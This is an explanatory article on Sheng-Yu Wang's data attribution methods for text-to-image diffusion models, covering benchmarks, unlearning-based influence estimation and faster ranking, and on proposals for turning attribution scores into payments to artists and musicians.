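# Sheng-Yu Wang's data attribution research and the debate over crediting and paying artists

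## The 2023 benchmark and the hope of paying creators

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. Developers train it on a large collection of captioned images, called the training set. For the best-known generators, this set contains millions or billions of pictures from the internet, many of them made by photographers, painters and illustrators. Nobody can tell directly from a generated image whose work shaped it. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate which items in a model's training data influenced a given output, and sometimes by how much.

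Part of the interest in the problem is about money. In *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, a guest lecture at MIT, Jun-Yan Zhu compares generators with ordinary content platforms, where it is standard to pay contributors and let them withdraw. Users of a generator see only generated images, not the contributors' own work, and by then the training images are "entangled" in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

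Zhu is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sheng-Yu Wang, a doctoral student in Zhu's group, is the lead author of three papers on attribution, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the first, *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing attribution methods. In the later two papers, Wang and colleagues used a different technique, unlearning. In *Tracing Generated Content Back to Training Data*, the abstract for a thesis defence in July 2026, Wang still wrote that it "remains a mystery" which data points a large model relies on for a given image.

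### Looking alike and having influence

Most of this research concerns diffusion models. To train one, a program takes an image from the training set, mixes in random noise, and has a neural network guess the noise. If x₀ is the original image and ε the noise, the network receives

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t sets how much of the image survives at noise level t. The loss is the average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖², the squared gap between the network's guess ε_θ and the true noise, with c standing for the caption. A higher loss on an image means that the model represents that image less well. After training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left.

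A different kind of network, an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Researchers call the result a feature space. Two well-known encoders are CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, and DINO, which was trained on images without labels. Comparing two lists takes little computation, so researchers can search hundreds of millions of training images for the ones nearest to a generated picture. Those images resemble the picture, but they did not necessarily influence it.

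But a picture can closely resemble a generated image without having influenced it, because influence depends on what happened in training. Suppose two tourists photograph the same lighthouse a minute apart, and only one of the photographs is in the training set. If the generator later produces a picture of the lighthouse, both photographs will be about equally close to it in any sensible feature space, but the one left out of training cannot have influenced it.

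Counterfactual influence captures the difference. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) call a collection of training images influential for an output if a model trained from scratch without that collection cannot reproduce the output. The definition is about collections. If the training set holds 500 near-identical photographs of the lighthouse, leaving out one changes almost nothing, while leaving out all 500 may well make the model unable to draw it.

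Nobody can apply this definition directly to a large generator, because a training set of N images has 2^N subsets and training even one large model is too expensive for most laboratories. So in 2023 there were no right answers to check an attribution method against, and Wang's team set out to provide some.

### Adobe's part in the research

Wang and Zhu worked at Carnegie Mellon, and Alexei Efros worked at UC Berkeley. Richard Zhang, a co-author of all three papers, is at Adobe Research, part of the company that makes Photoshop. Aaron Hertzmann, also of Adobe Research, read a draft of the first paper and co-authored the next two. The project started while Wang was an intern at Adobe. Wang's late-2025 CV lists the internship as starting in May 2022 and still continuing.

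Adobe also helped fund the 2023 work with a gift, as did J.P. Morgan Chase with a faculty award. The acknowledgments of the 2024 paper list no Adobe funding, but those of *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) again include Adobe among several funders. Some of the data for the 2023 paper came from Behance, Adobe's portfolio site for designers and illustrators.

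Adobe has a commercial interest in the question. It markets Firefly, its family of image generators, as safe for commercial use. Adobe reports that it trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and public-domain work, and it pays its stock contributors. The company also says that training on web images without permission, as many competitors do, is unfair to creators. A dependable way to trace influence would suit Adobe's business. In *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026*, written for Adobe Research about one of its watermarking methods, Collomosse (2026) hopes that attribution, together with provenance standards, could let creators give consent and receive compensation. Wang's 2023 experiments used the open-source model Stable Diffusion, not Firefly, and the team released its code, models and dataset.

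### Adding a picture instead of removing one

Wang's team added a picture to the training set to see what would change, although removing one would be the more obvious experiment.

The researchers began with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They then fine-tuned it on one or a few new pictures, which they called the exemplar, using Custom Diffusion. This method ties the exemplar to a made-up word and needs about six minutes and 75 megabytes per model. Because the researchers added the exemplar themselves, they know it influenced the images generated from prompts containing that word.

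They repeated the procedure more than 18,000 times. About 6,900 of the models learned a single object from one photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The team had first removed categories that Custom Diffusion could not reproduce faithfully. The other 11,000 or so models learned a style. Most of the style sets came from Behance, where users had grouped similar-looking images, with about seven images to a set. Another 255 came from Artchive, a website of paintings by artists such as Cézanne and Botero, with about twelve to a set. ChatGPT wrote some of the prompts, and the researchers made others from templates, asking for example for a tattoo of the object or a painting of a flower in the style. The models produced over 4 million images.

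For each generated image, the test mixes the exemplar into a million random LAION images and ranks them all by their closeness to the generated image in a feature space. The main score, Recall@10, is the proportion of exemplar images ranked in the top ten. Random guessing would score about 0.00001.

Wang's team also used part of the data to improve the feature spaces through contrastive tuning. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear layer on top to pull an exemplar and its own generated images together and push other exemplars away. They could not use LAION images as the ones to push away, because the layer would then have learned to tell ImageNet from LAION. The team also tried a more flexible two-layer network, but it overfitted and did far worse than no tuning.

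These are the Recall@10 scores of DINO and CLIP, averaged over the four test cases for objects and the four for styles, with the tuned versions trained on both kinds of data:

| Feature space | Objects, before tuning | Objects, after tuning | Styles, before tuning | Styles, after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

DINO does respectably on objects, finding the one right photograph among a million more than half the time with no special training. Styles are much harder, and many artists worry about style. Some of the shortfall arises because twelve paintings cannot all fit in the top ten results. But even in the top hundred, tuned CLIP recovers only 44 to 55 percent of the Artchive paintings, depending on the type of prompt.

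Two more specialised tools, ALADIN, an encoder designed to describe artistic style, and SSCD, a detector of copied images, did worse on styles than DINO or CLIP. Features from inside Stable Diffusion scored 0.28 on objects and 0.20 on styles. Only near-copies were easy to attribute. When the team tested Stable Diffusion outputs that other researchers had identified as memorised training images, the method gave the matching originals high scores. In these rare cases, one picture plausibly accounts for nearly everything in the output.

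In the MIT lecture, Zhu describes another limitation of the benchmark: "Pretraining set is ignored." Tuned DINO scores 0.86 on object categories it did not see in tuning when the prompts ask for ordinary scenes, but 0.63 when they ask for the same objects in forms such as tattoos and watercolours. The authors give the example of a charcoal picture of a bird, which presumably was influenced by both the photograph of the bird and charcoal drawings already in LAION. They concede that either would be a reasonable answer, but the benchmark accepts only the photograph.

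A control experiment in the appendix makes the gain from tuning look less impressive. The team described real pictures with an automatic captioner and had ordinary Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned on any exemplar, draw new images from the descriptions. They then tuned the encoders on these pairs and, separately, on an equal number of pairs from the benchmark. DINO's score rose from 0.376 to 0.406 with the benchmark data and to 0.393 with the control data. CLIP's rose from 0.271 to 0.363 and 0.359, respectively. As Wang and colleagues point out, the benchmark data did better. But CLIP improved nearly as much without any known influence in the data, which suggests that tuning mostly made it better at matching related pictures.

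### What an influence score of 34 percent means

A ranking gives no amounts, and anyone who wants to divide money needs amounts. So the 2023 method also turns similarities into percentages, the soft influence scores. If s is a candidate's similarity to the generated image and s₍₀₎ is the similarity of the best match, the candidate's score is

ReLU(exp[(s − s₍₀₎)/τ] − λ), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates

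where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The temperature τ controls how steeply the score falls as similarity falls, and the threshold λ cuts off weak matches altogether.

With τ at 1 and no threshold, the formula is useless because it gives each image almost no credit. Similarities run from −1 to 1, so the best match can outweigh the worst by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, and the credit is spread over a million candidates. In an example from the paper, five training images each score 0.0002 percent before calibration. After calibration, they score 34.37, 16.63, 12.18, 8.31 and 7.64 percent.

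Only τ and λ changed in between, while the model, the five pictures and their order stayed the same. The team chose the values that bring the scores for images from the customised models as close as possible to a target, which divides 100 percent among the exemplars and gives every LAION image zero. A score of 34 percent is therefore a calibrated retrieval probability, an estimate of how likely this candidate is to be the picture the researchers added, assuming they added one. It does not measure the picture's share in causing the image, because nobody removed the picture to see what would happen, and the target assigns zero to LAION images that the researchers believe had some influence. The lighthouse photograph that was never in the training set would also get a high score if someone included it among the candidates.

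The scores also depend on the choice of encoder and the size of the candidate pool, neither of which has much to do with any artist. For an image from a model tuned on paintings by Alfred Sisley, the top match gets 34.56 percent with untuned CLIP and 16.93 percent with tuned CLIP. If a fee were divided according to these scores, switching encoders would roughly halve the largest payment. When the team searched all 400 million pictures in one version of LAION for matches to ordinary Stable Diffusion images, the top scores in their three main examples were 1.23, 0.26 and 0.22 percent. They explain that such a large collection contains many more pictures of each concept, which then share the score more evenly. The generated images had no known exemplar, so the team could not check whether these scores were right.

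### From one exemplar to a thousand

An artist's picture is normally one of hundreds of millions used in a model's original training. Wang's team partly tested whether success at finding a single exemplar carries over to that situation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on random sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs from MSCOCO, which has several captions for each photograph. They used one caption per photograph for fine-tuning and the others as prompts. Then they tried to find the photographs among LAION images, using all their encoders, both tuned and untuned.

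They wanted to know whether the encoders that do well on the benchmark also do well here. For sets of 1, 10 and 100 photographs, the encoders mostly do, with correlations between the two scores of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.79 respectively. For 1,000 photographs the correlation is 0.10, which is close to no relationship. The absolute scores were also low, a few percent at best for the larger sets.

The phrase "generalization to larger sets" in the paper's abstract is fair for sets of up to a hundred images. But at a thousand images, which is still a tiny training set, the benchmark no longer predicted which method works. Wang and his coauthors acknowledge in the paper that a gap remains between exemplar models and general attribution.

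Wang and colleagues judged the earlier approach more harshly in their next paper, in 2024, describing it as having "limited generalization" to large-scale training. They tested attribution methods directly by removing the 500 images that a method ranked as most influential for an output, retraining a smaller generator without them, and measuring how much its loss on that output rose. The loss rose by 0.0048 for images chosen with DINO, with or without the 2023 tuning. For images chosen with CLIP, it rose by 0.0042 before the tuning and 0.0044 after it, compared with 0.0035 for images removed at random. Plain similarity therefore carried some information about counterfactual influence, and the 2023 tuning added little to it. The researchers still kept the benchmark as a second test because, they said, no other evaluation was tractable for large generators.

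### Three descriptions of the same work

In September 2023, shortly before the paper was presented at a computer vision conference, Carnegie Mellon University publicised it in *Addressing Copyright, Compensation Issues in Generative AI*, which covered two papers from Zhu's laboratory. The companion paper, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, with Nupur Kumari as lead author and Wang as a co-author, describes how to fine-tune a generator so that a request for a particular character or a living artist's style yields something generic. The method is a tool for artists who want to opt out of a generator, whereas attribution might reward those who stay in.

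The attribution paper has the most cautious wording on payment. Wang and colleagues write that fair attribution "opens potential possibilities where creators can be incentivized and rewarded for providing data", referring to what some future method might allow. They call their own contribution a first step toward benchmarking. In the announcement, Wang went a little further, saying that the algorithm could "potentially" serve to assign credit and that "Eventually, the goal is to fairly compensate data owners". Wang gave no date for this goal. In its opening paragraphs, the university wrote without qualification that the algorithm "develops a way to compensate human creators".

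The experiments do not support that last version. The paper has no rule for dividing revenue, no price, and no way to identify who owns a picture. Its scores apply to whole images, whereas Carnegie Mellon University wrote of quantifying how much each artist contributed to a new watercolour. Turning image scores into artist scores would require knowing who made each picture in LAION. In the benchmark, the researchers knew which pictures belonged together only because they had chosen the sets themselves. Later in the announcement, the university more carefully describes the algorithms as being in the early stages of development and lists how an attribution algorithm assesses each training image's influence among the open questions.

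## Finding influential images by unlearning, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 benchmark covered only outputs shaped by pictures that Wang's team had added. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate counterfactual influence on ordinary outputs. They defined influence this way because they think it best matches what people want from attribution.

Searching directly for the influential images is infeasible even with a small generator. The team used one trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. Training it takes about 16 hours on an A100, a processor common in AI research. There are roughly 10^1402 ways to pick 500 of those photographs, and a full search would require training a new model for each. Retraining with one photograph left out at a time would still take more than 200 years on one A100, and most of the removals would change almost nothing.

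So the researchers took two shortcuts. They replaced retraining with unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it forgets a chosen image. Unlearning every training image separately would still take 118,287 adjustments, so they instead unlearned the generated image once and checked which training images the model then represented less well.

### The update rule and the score

To make a model forget an image, one can change its weights so that its loss on that image rises. If nothing restrains the change, the model also loses the ability to draw everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Wang's team therefore minimised a quantity with two parts:

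−L(ẑ, θ) + (N/2) · (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

Here ẑ is the generated image together with its prompt, L is the loss, θ is the model's weights, θ₀ is their values before unlearning, and N is the number of training images. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. The first part falls as the loss on ẑ rises. The second part penalizes moving the weights, and the Fisher information matrix F makes the penalty larger for weights that strongly affect the loss on the training images.

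The penalty approximates the loss on the whole training set. Training has already brought that loss close to a minimum, where its slope is about zero, so the effect of small weight changes depends on the loss's curvature, which F estimates. The full matrix F would need an entry for every pair of weights, so the team kept only one number per weight, the average squared gradient over the training data.

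Applying Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum, and simplifying gives the update rule:

θ ← θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ, θ)

The gradient ∇L(ẑ, θ) is the direction in which the loss on the generated image rises fastest. Multiplying by F⁻¹, the inverse of F, reduces changes to weights that matter for the training set, and α sets the size of the step. A single step was enough for the MSCOCO model. The researchers changed only some of the weights in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image.

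If θ₋ẑ stands for the weights after unlearning, the score of a training image z is

τ(ẑ, z) = L(z, θ₋ẑ) − L(z, θ₀)

which is the rise in the model's loss on z. For most training images it should be near zero. A high score marks an image that the model lost along with the output.

Unlearning the output can reveal which training images produced it because, for a very small step, the score is proportional to ∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ, θ₀). This is an influence function, an older estimate of how removing the training image z would change the loss on the output ẑ. The expression has the same value if z and ẑ trade places, so in this limit unlearning the output gives the same result as unlearning the training image. Wang's team took larger steps and measured the new losses directly, because they expected the older formula's approximations to reduce accuracy.

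### Retraining without the top 500 images

The retraining test, where the 2023 tuning had added little, covered 110 generated images. For each image and attribution method, the researchers removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images the method ranked highest, then trained a new model from scratch. The MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 processor hours, equivalent to nearly nine years on a single A100.

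Besides the rise in loss, Wang and his colleagues measured how much the new model's picture differed from the original when both were generated from the same noise and prompt. This comparison is possible because diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to turn the same noise into nearly the same picture.

The closest competitor was D-TRAK, an influence-function method that Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, had introduced. These are the main results, with losses in thousandths and pixel differences (mean squared error) in hundredths:

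| Images chosen by | Loss change, 500 removed | Loss change, 1,000 removed | Loss change, 4,000 removed | Pixel difference, 500 removed | Pixel difference, 4,000 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

The loss change in the random row stays flat from 500 to 4,000 images, so the 3.5 presumably comes from training a new model and has little to do with which images are missing. If so, removing the 500 images chosen by unlearning added 2.1 to the loss change, compared with 1.9 for D-TRAK and 1.3 for DINO. Random removal had to take out about 57,500 images, almost half the training set, to do as much damage as removing the 500 that unlearning picked. This is good evidence that the method finds images that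 matter to a model of this size.

The evidence that unlearning beats D-TRAK is much weaker. The gap between them at 500 images is about the size of the standard error, and D-TRAK did clearly better on pixel difference. No one has a good explanation of why D-TRAK works. It replaces the diffusion loss with a simpler expression that has no theoretical justification, and Zheng and colleagues report that unjustified choices like this beat better-motivated ones by a large margin. When Wang's team tried the same replacement in their own method, the method performed worse.

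They also checked, in 40 cases, whether the retrained models had forgotten only the target picture or its whole subject. With 500 images removed, the pixel difference was 0.054 for the target picture, 0.039 for pictures with similar captions and 0.041 for unrelated ones. In one example, the retrained model could no longer reproduce a particular bus but could still draw other buses.

Wang and colleagues write that removing the influential images "indeed destroys the target image". Their illustrations support this, but the average effect is smaller. The CLIP similarity between the original picture and the regenerated one averaged 0.73 after removal of the 500 chosen images and 0.79 after random removal. Removing the chosen images therefore typically changed the output more than random removal did, but didn't make the original picture impossible to produce.

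A second test, on 20 models from the 2023 benchmark, may be more encouraging for artists. Unlearning matched the tuned 2023 encoders on objects and clearly beat them on artistic styles, where matching by similarity sometimes confuses a shared style with a shared subject. But it was slow, taking 100 steps and two hours to unlearn one image.

### From two hours to 19 milliseconds

Most of the time in the MSCOCO test is spent measuring the loss again on every training image. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues report that attributing one output takes 2.28 hours in total, on a processor that generates a picture in 21.5 seconds. Attribution therefore takes about 380 times as long as generating the picture.

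Image platforms typically charge users 5 to 10 cents per picture, and the authors argue that attribution costing far more than that can never be deployed. If an hour on the processor costs one dollar, attributing one image would cost $2.28, at least 22 times its price, excluding any payment to artists. MSCOCO is also thousands of times smaller than the training set of a commercial-scale generator.

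Wang's team used the slow method's rankings to train a faster one. They first improved the slow method with a more accurate approximation of F, which raised the loss change at 500 images from 5.57 to 5.83. Then they generated 5,000 new images, found the 10,000 training images nearest to each in DINO's feature space, and ranked them with the slow method, producing 50 million ranks.

They trained a small network on these ranks. Its input is a DINO description of an image joined to a CLIP description of the caption, and its output is a new list of numbers. The training adjusts these lists so that the similarity between a generated image's list and a training image's list predicts how highly the slow method would rank that training image. In one training example out of ten, the team used a random image from outside the 10,000 neighbours and gave it the worst rank, so that the network would give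 unrelated images low similarity.

The result is a feature space built for attribution. A platform would compute the list for each training image once and store it. For each new output, it would compute one more list and search for the nearest matches, which takes 18.7 milliseconds, about 440,000 times faster than the slow method. The stored lists for MSCOCO take up 354 megabytes, while D-TRAK needs 30 gigabytes, more than the training images take up.

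The fast method is less accurate than the slow one. With 500 images removed, its loss change is 5.28, compared with 5.83 for the slow method and 5.44 for D-TRAK, which takes 46.7 seconds. The same DINO and CLIP features score 4.88 without training on ranks. Random removal produces a change of 3.5. Measured against that baseline, the fast method keeps about three quarters of the slow method's advantage, but the features without rank training already had nearly 60 percent of it. The fast method is the best the team tested at this speed, though much of its success still comes from ordinary similarity.

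The slow method also has to run many times before the fast one can be built. Collecting the ranks for Stable Diffusion took about 17,000 processor hours. Because the ranks are specific to one model, a company would probably have to repeat at least part of this work for each new generator.

### An order of images without amounts

Speed removes one obstacle to payment, but the fast method only ranks images by influence. It could return the same kind of ranked list for an output that owes most of its content to a single photograph as for one that owes a little to each of ten thousand, although fair payment would differ greatly between the two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not preserve how much influence each image had or how concentrated that influence was.

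The researchers also tried to predict the slow method's scores directly. On a measure of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect, the network trained on scores reached 0.009, while the one trained on ranks reached 0.724. The slow method gives amounts, but these are changes in loss, which need not add up to a fixed total and can be negative. A platform would still have to decide how to turn them into shares.

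Both methods also score images one at a time. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues concede that groups of images may interact in ways that such scores miss. Near-duplicates, like the 500 lighthouse photographs, are the simplest case. They didn't use a standard attribution test that requires less computation, because it assumes that scores can be added together, which is not true of their method. A payment scheme would face this problem immediately, because an illustrator with 200 pictures in the training set would want to know their combined effect. The Shapley value, a payment rule from game theory, is one attempt to address this problem.

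The largest gap in the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion. Retraining it would have taken too much computation, so the team tested only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. They could not run the slow method on all 400 million LAION images, so for each test output they used CLIP to preselect 100,000 candidates and compared the two methods' rankings of them. The fast method predicted the slow method's ranking better than untrained features did. But this agreement is little evidence of influence if the slow method is wrong, and the authors write that they "cannot definitively verify" that the attributions reflect true influence at this scale.

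The shortlist is another risk, because the method can't find an influential image outside it. On MSCOCO, the team found that shortlisting did little harm. The loss change was the same with 500 images removed and fell from 10.7 to 9.7 with 4,000 removed. But that shortlist held about one in twelve training images, while the one for Stable Diffusion held one in 4,000.

Some of the Stable Diffusion results also look strange. For a picture whose prompt mentioned a warrior helmet, both methods retrieved helmets rather than faces wearing helmets. For another, whose prompt mentioned magical owls, they retrieved owl pictures although the generated image contained no owl. On MSCOCO, image features had predicted the slow method's rankings better than text features, but on Stable Diffusion, text features were indispensable. Perhaps the large model depends that much on captions, or perhaps the slow method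 works less well on it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that influence-based methods may weaken on very large models. Under a payment scheme, which explanation is correct would decide whether a painter of owls was paid for a picture without owls.

### What Wang and Zhu have said about payment

These papers discuss payment only briefly and conditionally. In 2024, Wang and colleagues listed "informing a compensation model for rewarding contributors" among the potential applications of attribution. In 2025, the team called the reduced computation a step towards making attribution feasible for a compensation model. Neither paper proposes a payment formula or specifies who would pay.

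Other researchers have similar aims. Zheng and colleagues present attribution as a way to ensure contributors are "fairly compensated or credited". In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, a team from Sony AI applies unlearning to a text-to-music model, hoping this will lead to a fairer system for acknowledging artists.

The slides that Wang and colleagues prepared for the NeurIPS 2024 conference explain the method and its results but never mention payment, credit or compensation. Wang's late-2025 CV lists two talks on attribution (a thesis proposal at Carnegie Mellon in November 2024 and a talk at MIT in May 2025) but links to no recording of either. The abstract for the proposal, Wang's *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024), lists effective, scalable and interpretable attribution as its goals and also doesn't mention money.

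Zhu makes the fuller argument about artists' rights in the MIT guest lecture. Zhu twice shows a slide stating that generators use the work of artists and photographers "without Consent" and "without Compensation". The first time, Zhu follows it with the laboratory's method for removing a concept or style from a model, and the second time with its work on attribution, including unlearning. A slide near the end connects removal and attribution with the phrases "Incentivize Opt-in" and "Enable Opt-out", meaning that creators would have a reason to contribute their work and a way to withdraw it. The slides do not explain how large the incentive should be or how to calculate it.

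By 2026, Wang's research had moved towards explaining attributions. In the abstract for the July 2026 thesis defence, Wang reports that the relative importance of text and visual features "shifts drastically across different settings", and does not mention payment. Wang also introduces TPIPS, which measures similarity in one chosen respect, such as colour or pose, and is intended for finer analysis of attribution results.

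*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) describes TPIPS, a measure of visual similarity built from about a million human judgments. People saw three images and picked the odd one out in a named respect. Two people agreed 67.5 percent of the time on average. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with a person 58.4 percent of the time, and TPIPS came within 2.8 points of the human figure. It could help describe whether an influential painting resembles an output in brushwork or palette. However, TPIPS measures how people see similarity, and the paper does not include paying artists among the applications it discusses.

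## Turning attribution scores into payments, 2024 to 2026

A platform might sell a generated picture for ten cents and set aside three cents for the people whose images trained the model. The fast 2025 method only ranks the images, so the platform would still need to measure how much each one contributed and decide how to divide the three cents when contributions overlap. The artists would want a way to check the scores, because the company paying them would also be computing the scores.

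Sheng-Yu Wang's papers leave these problems open. Other researchers have worked on them, most of them in connection with AI-generated music.

### Two artists with interchangeable work

Leaving out a contribution to see what is lost doesn't measure its value correctly when contributions overlap. Suppose an output is worth 1, and a model can produce it after training on the work of either of two artists, but not if both are left out. If only one artist is left out, the model can still produce the output from the other's work. Each artist therefore scores 0, although their work together is worth 1.

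The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by adding contributors one at a time and averaging over every possible order. If the first artist comes first, that artist raises the worth from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second artist adds 1. Each artist's average is one half. In general, contributor i receives

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

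where S is the set of contributors who come before i, and v(S) is what that set is worth on its own. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the payments add up to the total, equal contributors get equal pay, someone who adds the same amount to every group gets exactly that amount, and the payments for two outputs can simply be added together.

### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, applied this rule to image generators. The lead author is Jiachen Wang of Princeton University, not Sheng-Yu Wang. The contributors are copyright owners, and a group S of owners is worth

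v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

for an output x. Here p_S(x) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a model trained on the group's data produces x, and p_∅(x) is the same quantity for a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain images. Data is valuable if adding it makes the output much more likely. An owner's Shapley Royalty Share is that owner's Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero. An owner with a share of 0.4 would get 40 cents of every dollar the developer passes on.

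Jiachen Wang and colleagues tested the rule on four painters by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on different combinations of their works. The rule gave the largest share to the painter whose style a picture imitated, and it split the credit when a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh and Monet. These are easy cases because the prompts name the painters and Stable Diffusion had presumably been trained on many Van Gogh paintings before the experiment.

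I would put more weight on a test with company logos.

The team asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four owners in the experiment held, and the shares came out nearly equal. The researchers count this as a success because the rule favours no owner. But the rule divides each owner's Shapley value by the total, which discards the original amounts and makes the shares always add up to 100 percent. From a fixed pot, the owners would therefore collect as much in total for an output that drew on none of their work as for a near-copy of one owner's work.

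How much money the artists share is a separate decision. Jiachen Wang's team suggests using the same mathematics to make it, by counting the developer as another contributor and giving any group without the developer a value of zero. The two-artist example then has six possible orders, and the developer adds 1 in the four where at least one artist joins before the developer. The developer would keep two thirds, and each artist would get one sixth. The developer's share was also far larger than any artist's in the team's own experiments.

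The full calculation needs a model for every combination of owners. Four owners have 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. To save work, the researchers propose sampling only some of the orders, fine-tuning one model on each owner's data in turn, and calculating shares for a small sample of sales, but they still expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners. Small owners, including most individual illustrators, would have shares that are mostly insignificant and also noisy, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results.

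Owners could also game the rule. If the first artist in the example registers the same works again under a second name, the rule splits the payment equally among three interchangeable owners, and the artist collects two thirds. Jiachen Wang's team acknowledges that owners can manipulate the shares by copying data and leaves a defence to future work.

### A licence fee and a royalty for the whole catalogue

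In July 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, took the errors in attribution scores as their starting point. In their framework, a music platform licenses a creator's whole catalogue, all or nothing, and pays for each billing period

f + ρ · â · π

where f is a fixed licence fee, ρ is a royalty rate between 0 and 1, â is the catalogue's measured attribution score, and π is the platform's revenue. Scoring catalogues instead of songs makes sense for payment, since the money goes to the owner anyway.

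The split between fee and royalty depends on informativeness, which measures how well the score tracks the catalogue's true contribution a*:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. With ordinary random error it runs from 0, for a score that carries no information, to 1, for a perfect one. The recommended royalty rate is

ρ = I / α, kept between 0 and 1

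where α is the creator's aversion to risk. A higher rate ties pay more closely to contribution, and this benefit grows in proportion to ρ. It also makes pay more volatile, and this cost grows with ρ². The formula gives the rate at which the benefit exceeds the cost by the most. For a creator with α = 2, perfect scores would give a rate of 0.5, and useless scores would leave only the fee.

Attribution has a limited effect on a creator's total pay, because the platform sets the fee so that the creator is just willing to sign, given what they could earn without the deal. As AI music displaces the creator's own sales, those outside earnings fall and the platform can offer less. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a platform interested only in profit would pay no royalty, even with perfect attribution scores, because it would have to compensate the creator for the extra risk and would gain nothing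 in return. Their royalty rate is a benchmark for a platform, auditor or regulator that wants pay to reflect contribution.

To measure informativeness, the team fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a music generator, on 475 tracks from 22 artists' catalogues. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one catalogue, and measured how much the loss increased on 200 generated clips. They compared these increases with the scores from two methods, EK-FAC (a form of influence function) and D-TRAK (the closest competitor in Wang's 2024 tests).

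| Measure | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank correlation with retraining | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average linear correlation with retraining | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median scale of the scores relative to the true effect | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogues whose scores ran in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogues with more signal than noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Neither method came close to ranking the artists correctly for a given clip. For payments, the scale of the scores matters even more than the ranking. The two methods rank about equally well, but EK-FAC's scores are typically about 1,500 times larger relative to the true effect, so a platform that multiplied raw scores by revenue would pay very different sums depending on which method it used. For the catalogues with scores in the wrong direction, payments would tend to fall as the true contribution rose.

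After correction for scale, the median catalogue's informativeness was about 0.05, which gives a royalty rate of about 0.024 when risk aversion (α) is 2. At that level, no artist qualified for a mainly royalty-based contract. With α at 1 or below, one artist did, a classical musician with 31 tracks, but only under D-TRAK. Under the framework, nearly every artist would therefore receive a fixed fee. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve 25- to 40-fold to recover half of the loss from inaccurate attribution. Results from a pilot with 100 artists, a different kind of music model and two other attribution methods were consistent with these findings.

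The measure of true contribution also has weaknesses. It retrains the model without one catalogue at a time, so two artists with interchangeable work would both score near zero, a problem the Shapley value was meant to solve. Some of the rise in loss may also come from retraining itself, as it did when Sheng-Yu Wang's team removed random images.

Artists would find the scores hard to check because methods like EK-FAC require access to the model. Zhang and colleagues want platforms to disclose how informative their scores are, and suggest that auditors or royalty collection societies could verify the measurements.

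### The same tracks for every song

In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (October 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues judge that influence estimates are not yet reliable enough to base royalties on, because researchers can rarely retrain a large model to confirm them. They also cite a finding that the same training tracks can rank at the top for different outputs.

In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) computed attribution scores for a three-stage music generator, using 7,148 outputs per stage, and measured how strongly the scores for one output correlated with the scores for another. A value of 1 means that every output produces essentially the same ranking. TRAK, the method from which D-TRAK descends, reached 0.991 in the second stage but only 0.076 in the first. Two newer methods, LoGra and FactGraSS, stayed near 0.01 in the first stage. A platform that used TRAK's second-stage scores to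 set payments would pay the same musicians whatever its users asked for, but this problem affects particular combinations of method and stage.

In a separate test of only four methods, on a model with known retraining results, Han and colleagues found that the methods with the most repetitive scores were also the least accurate.

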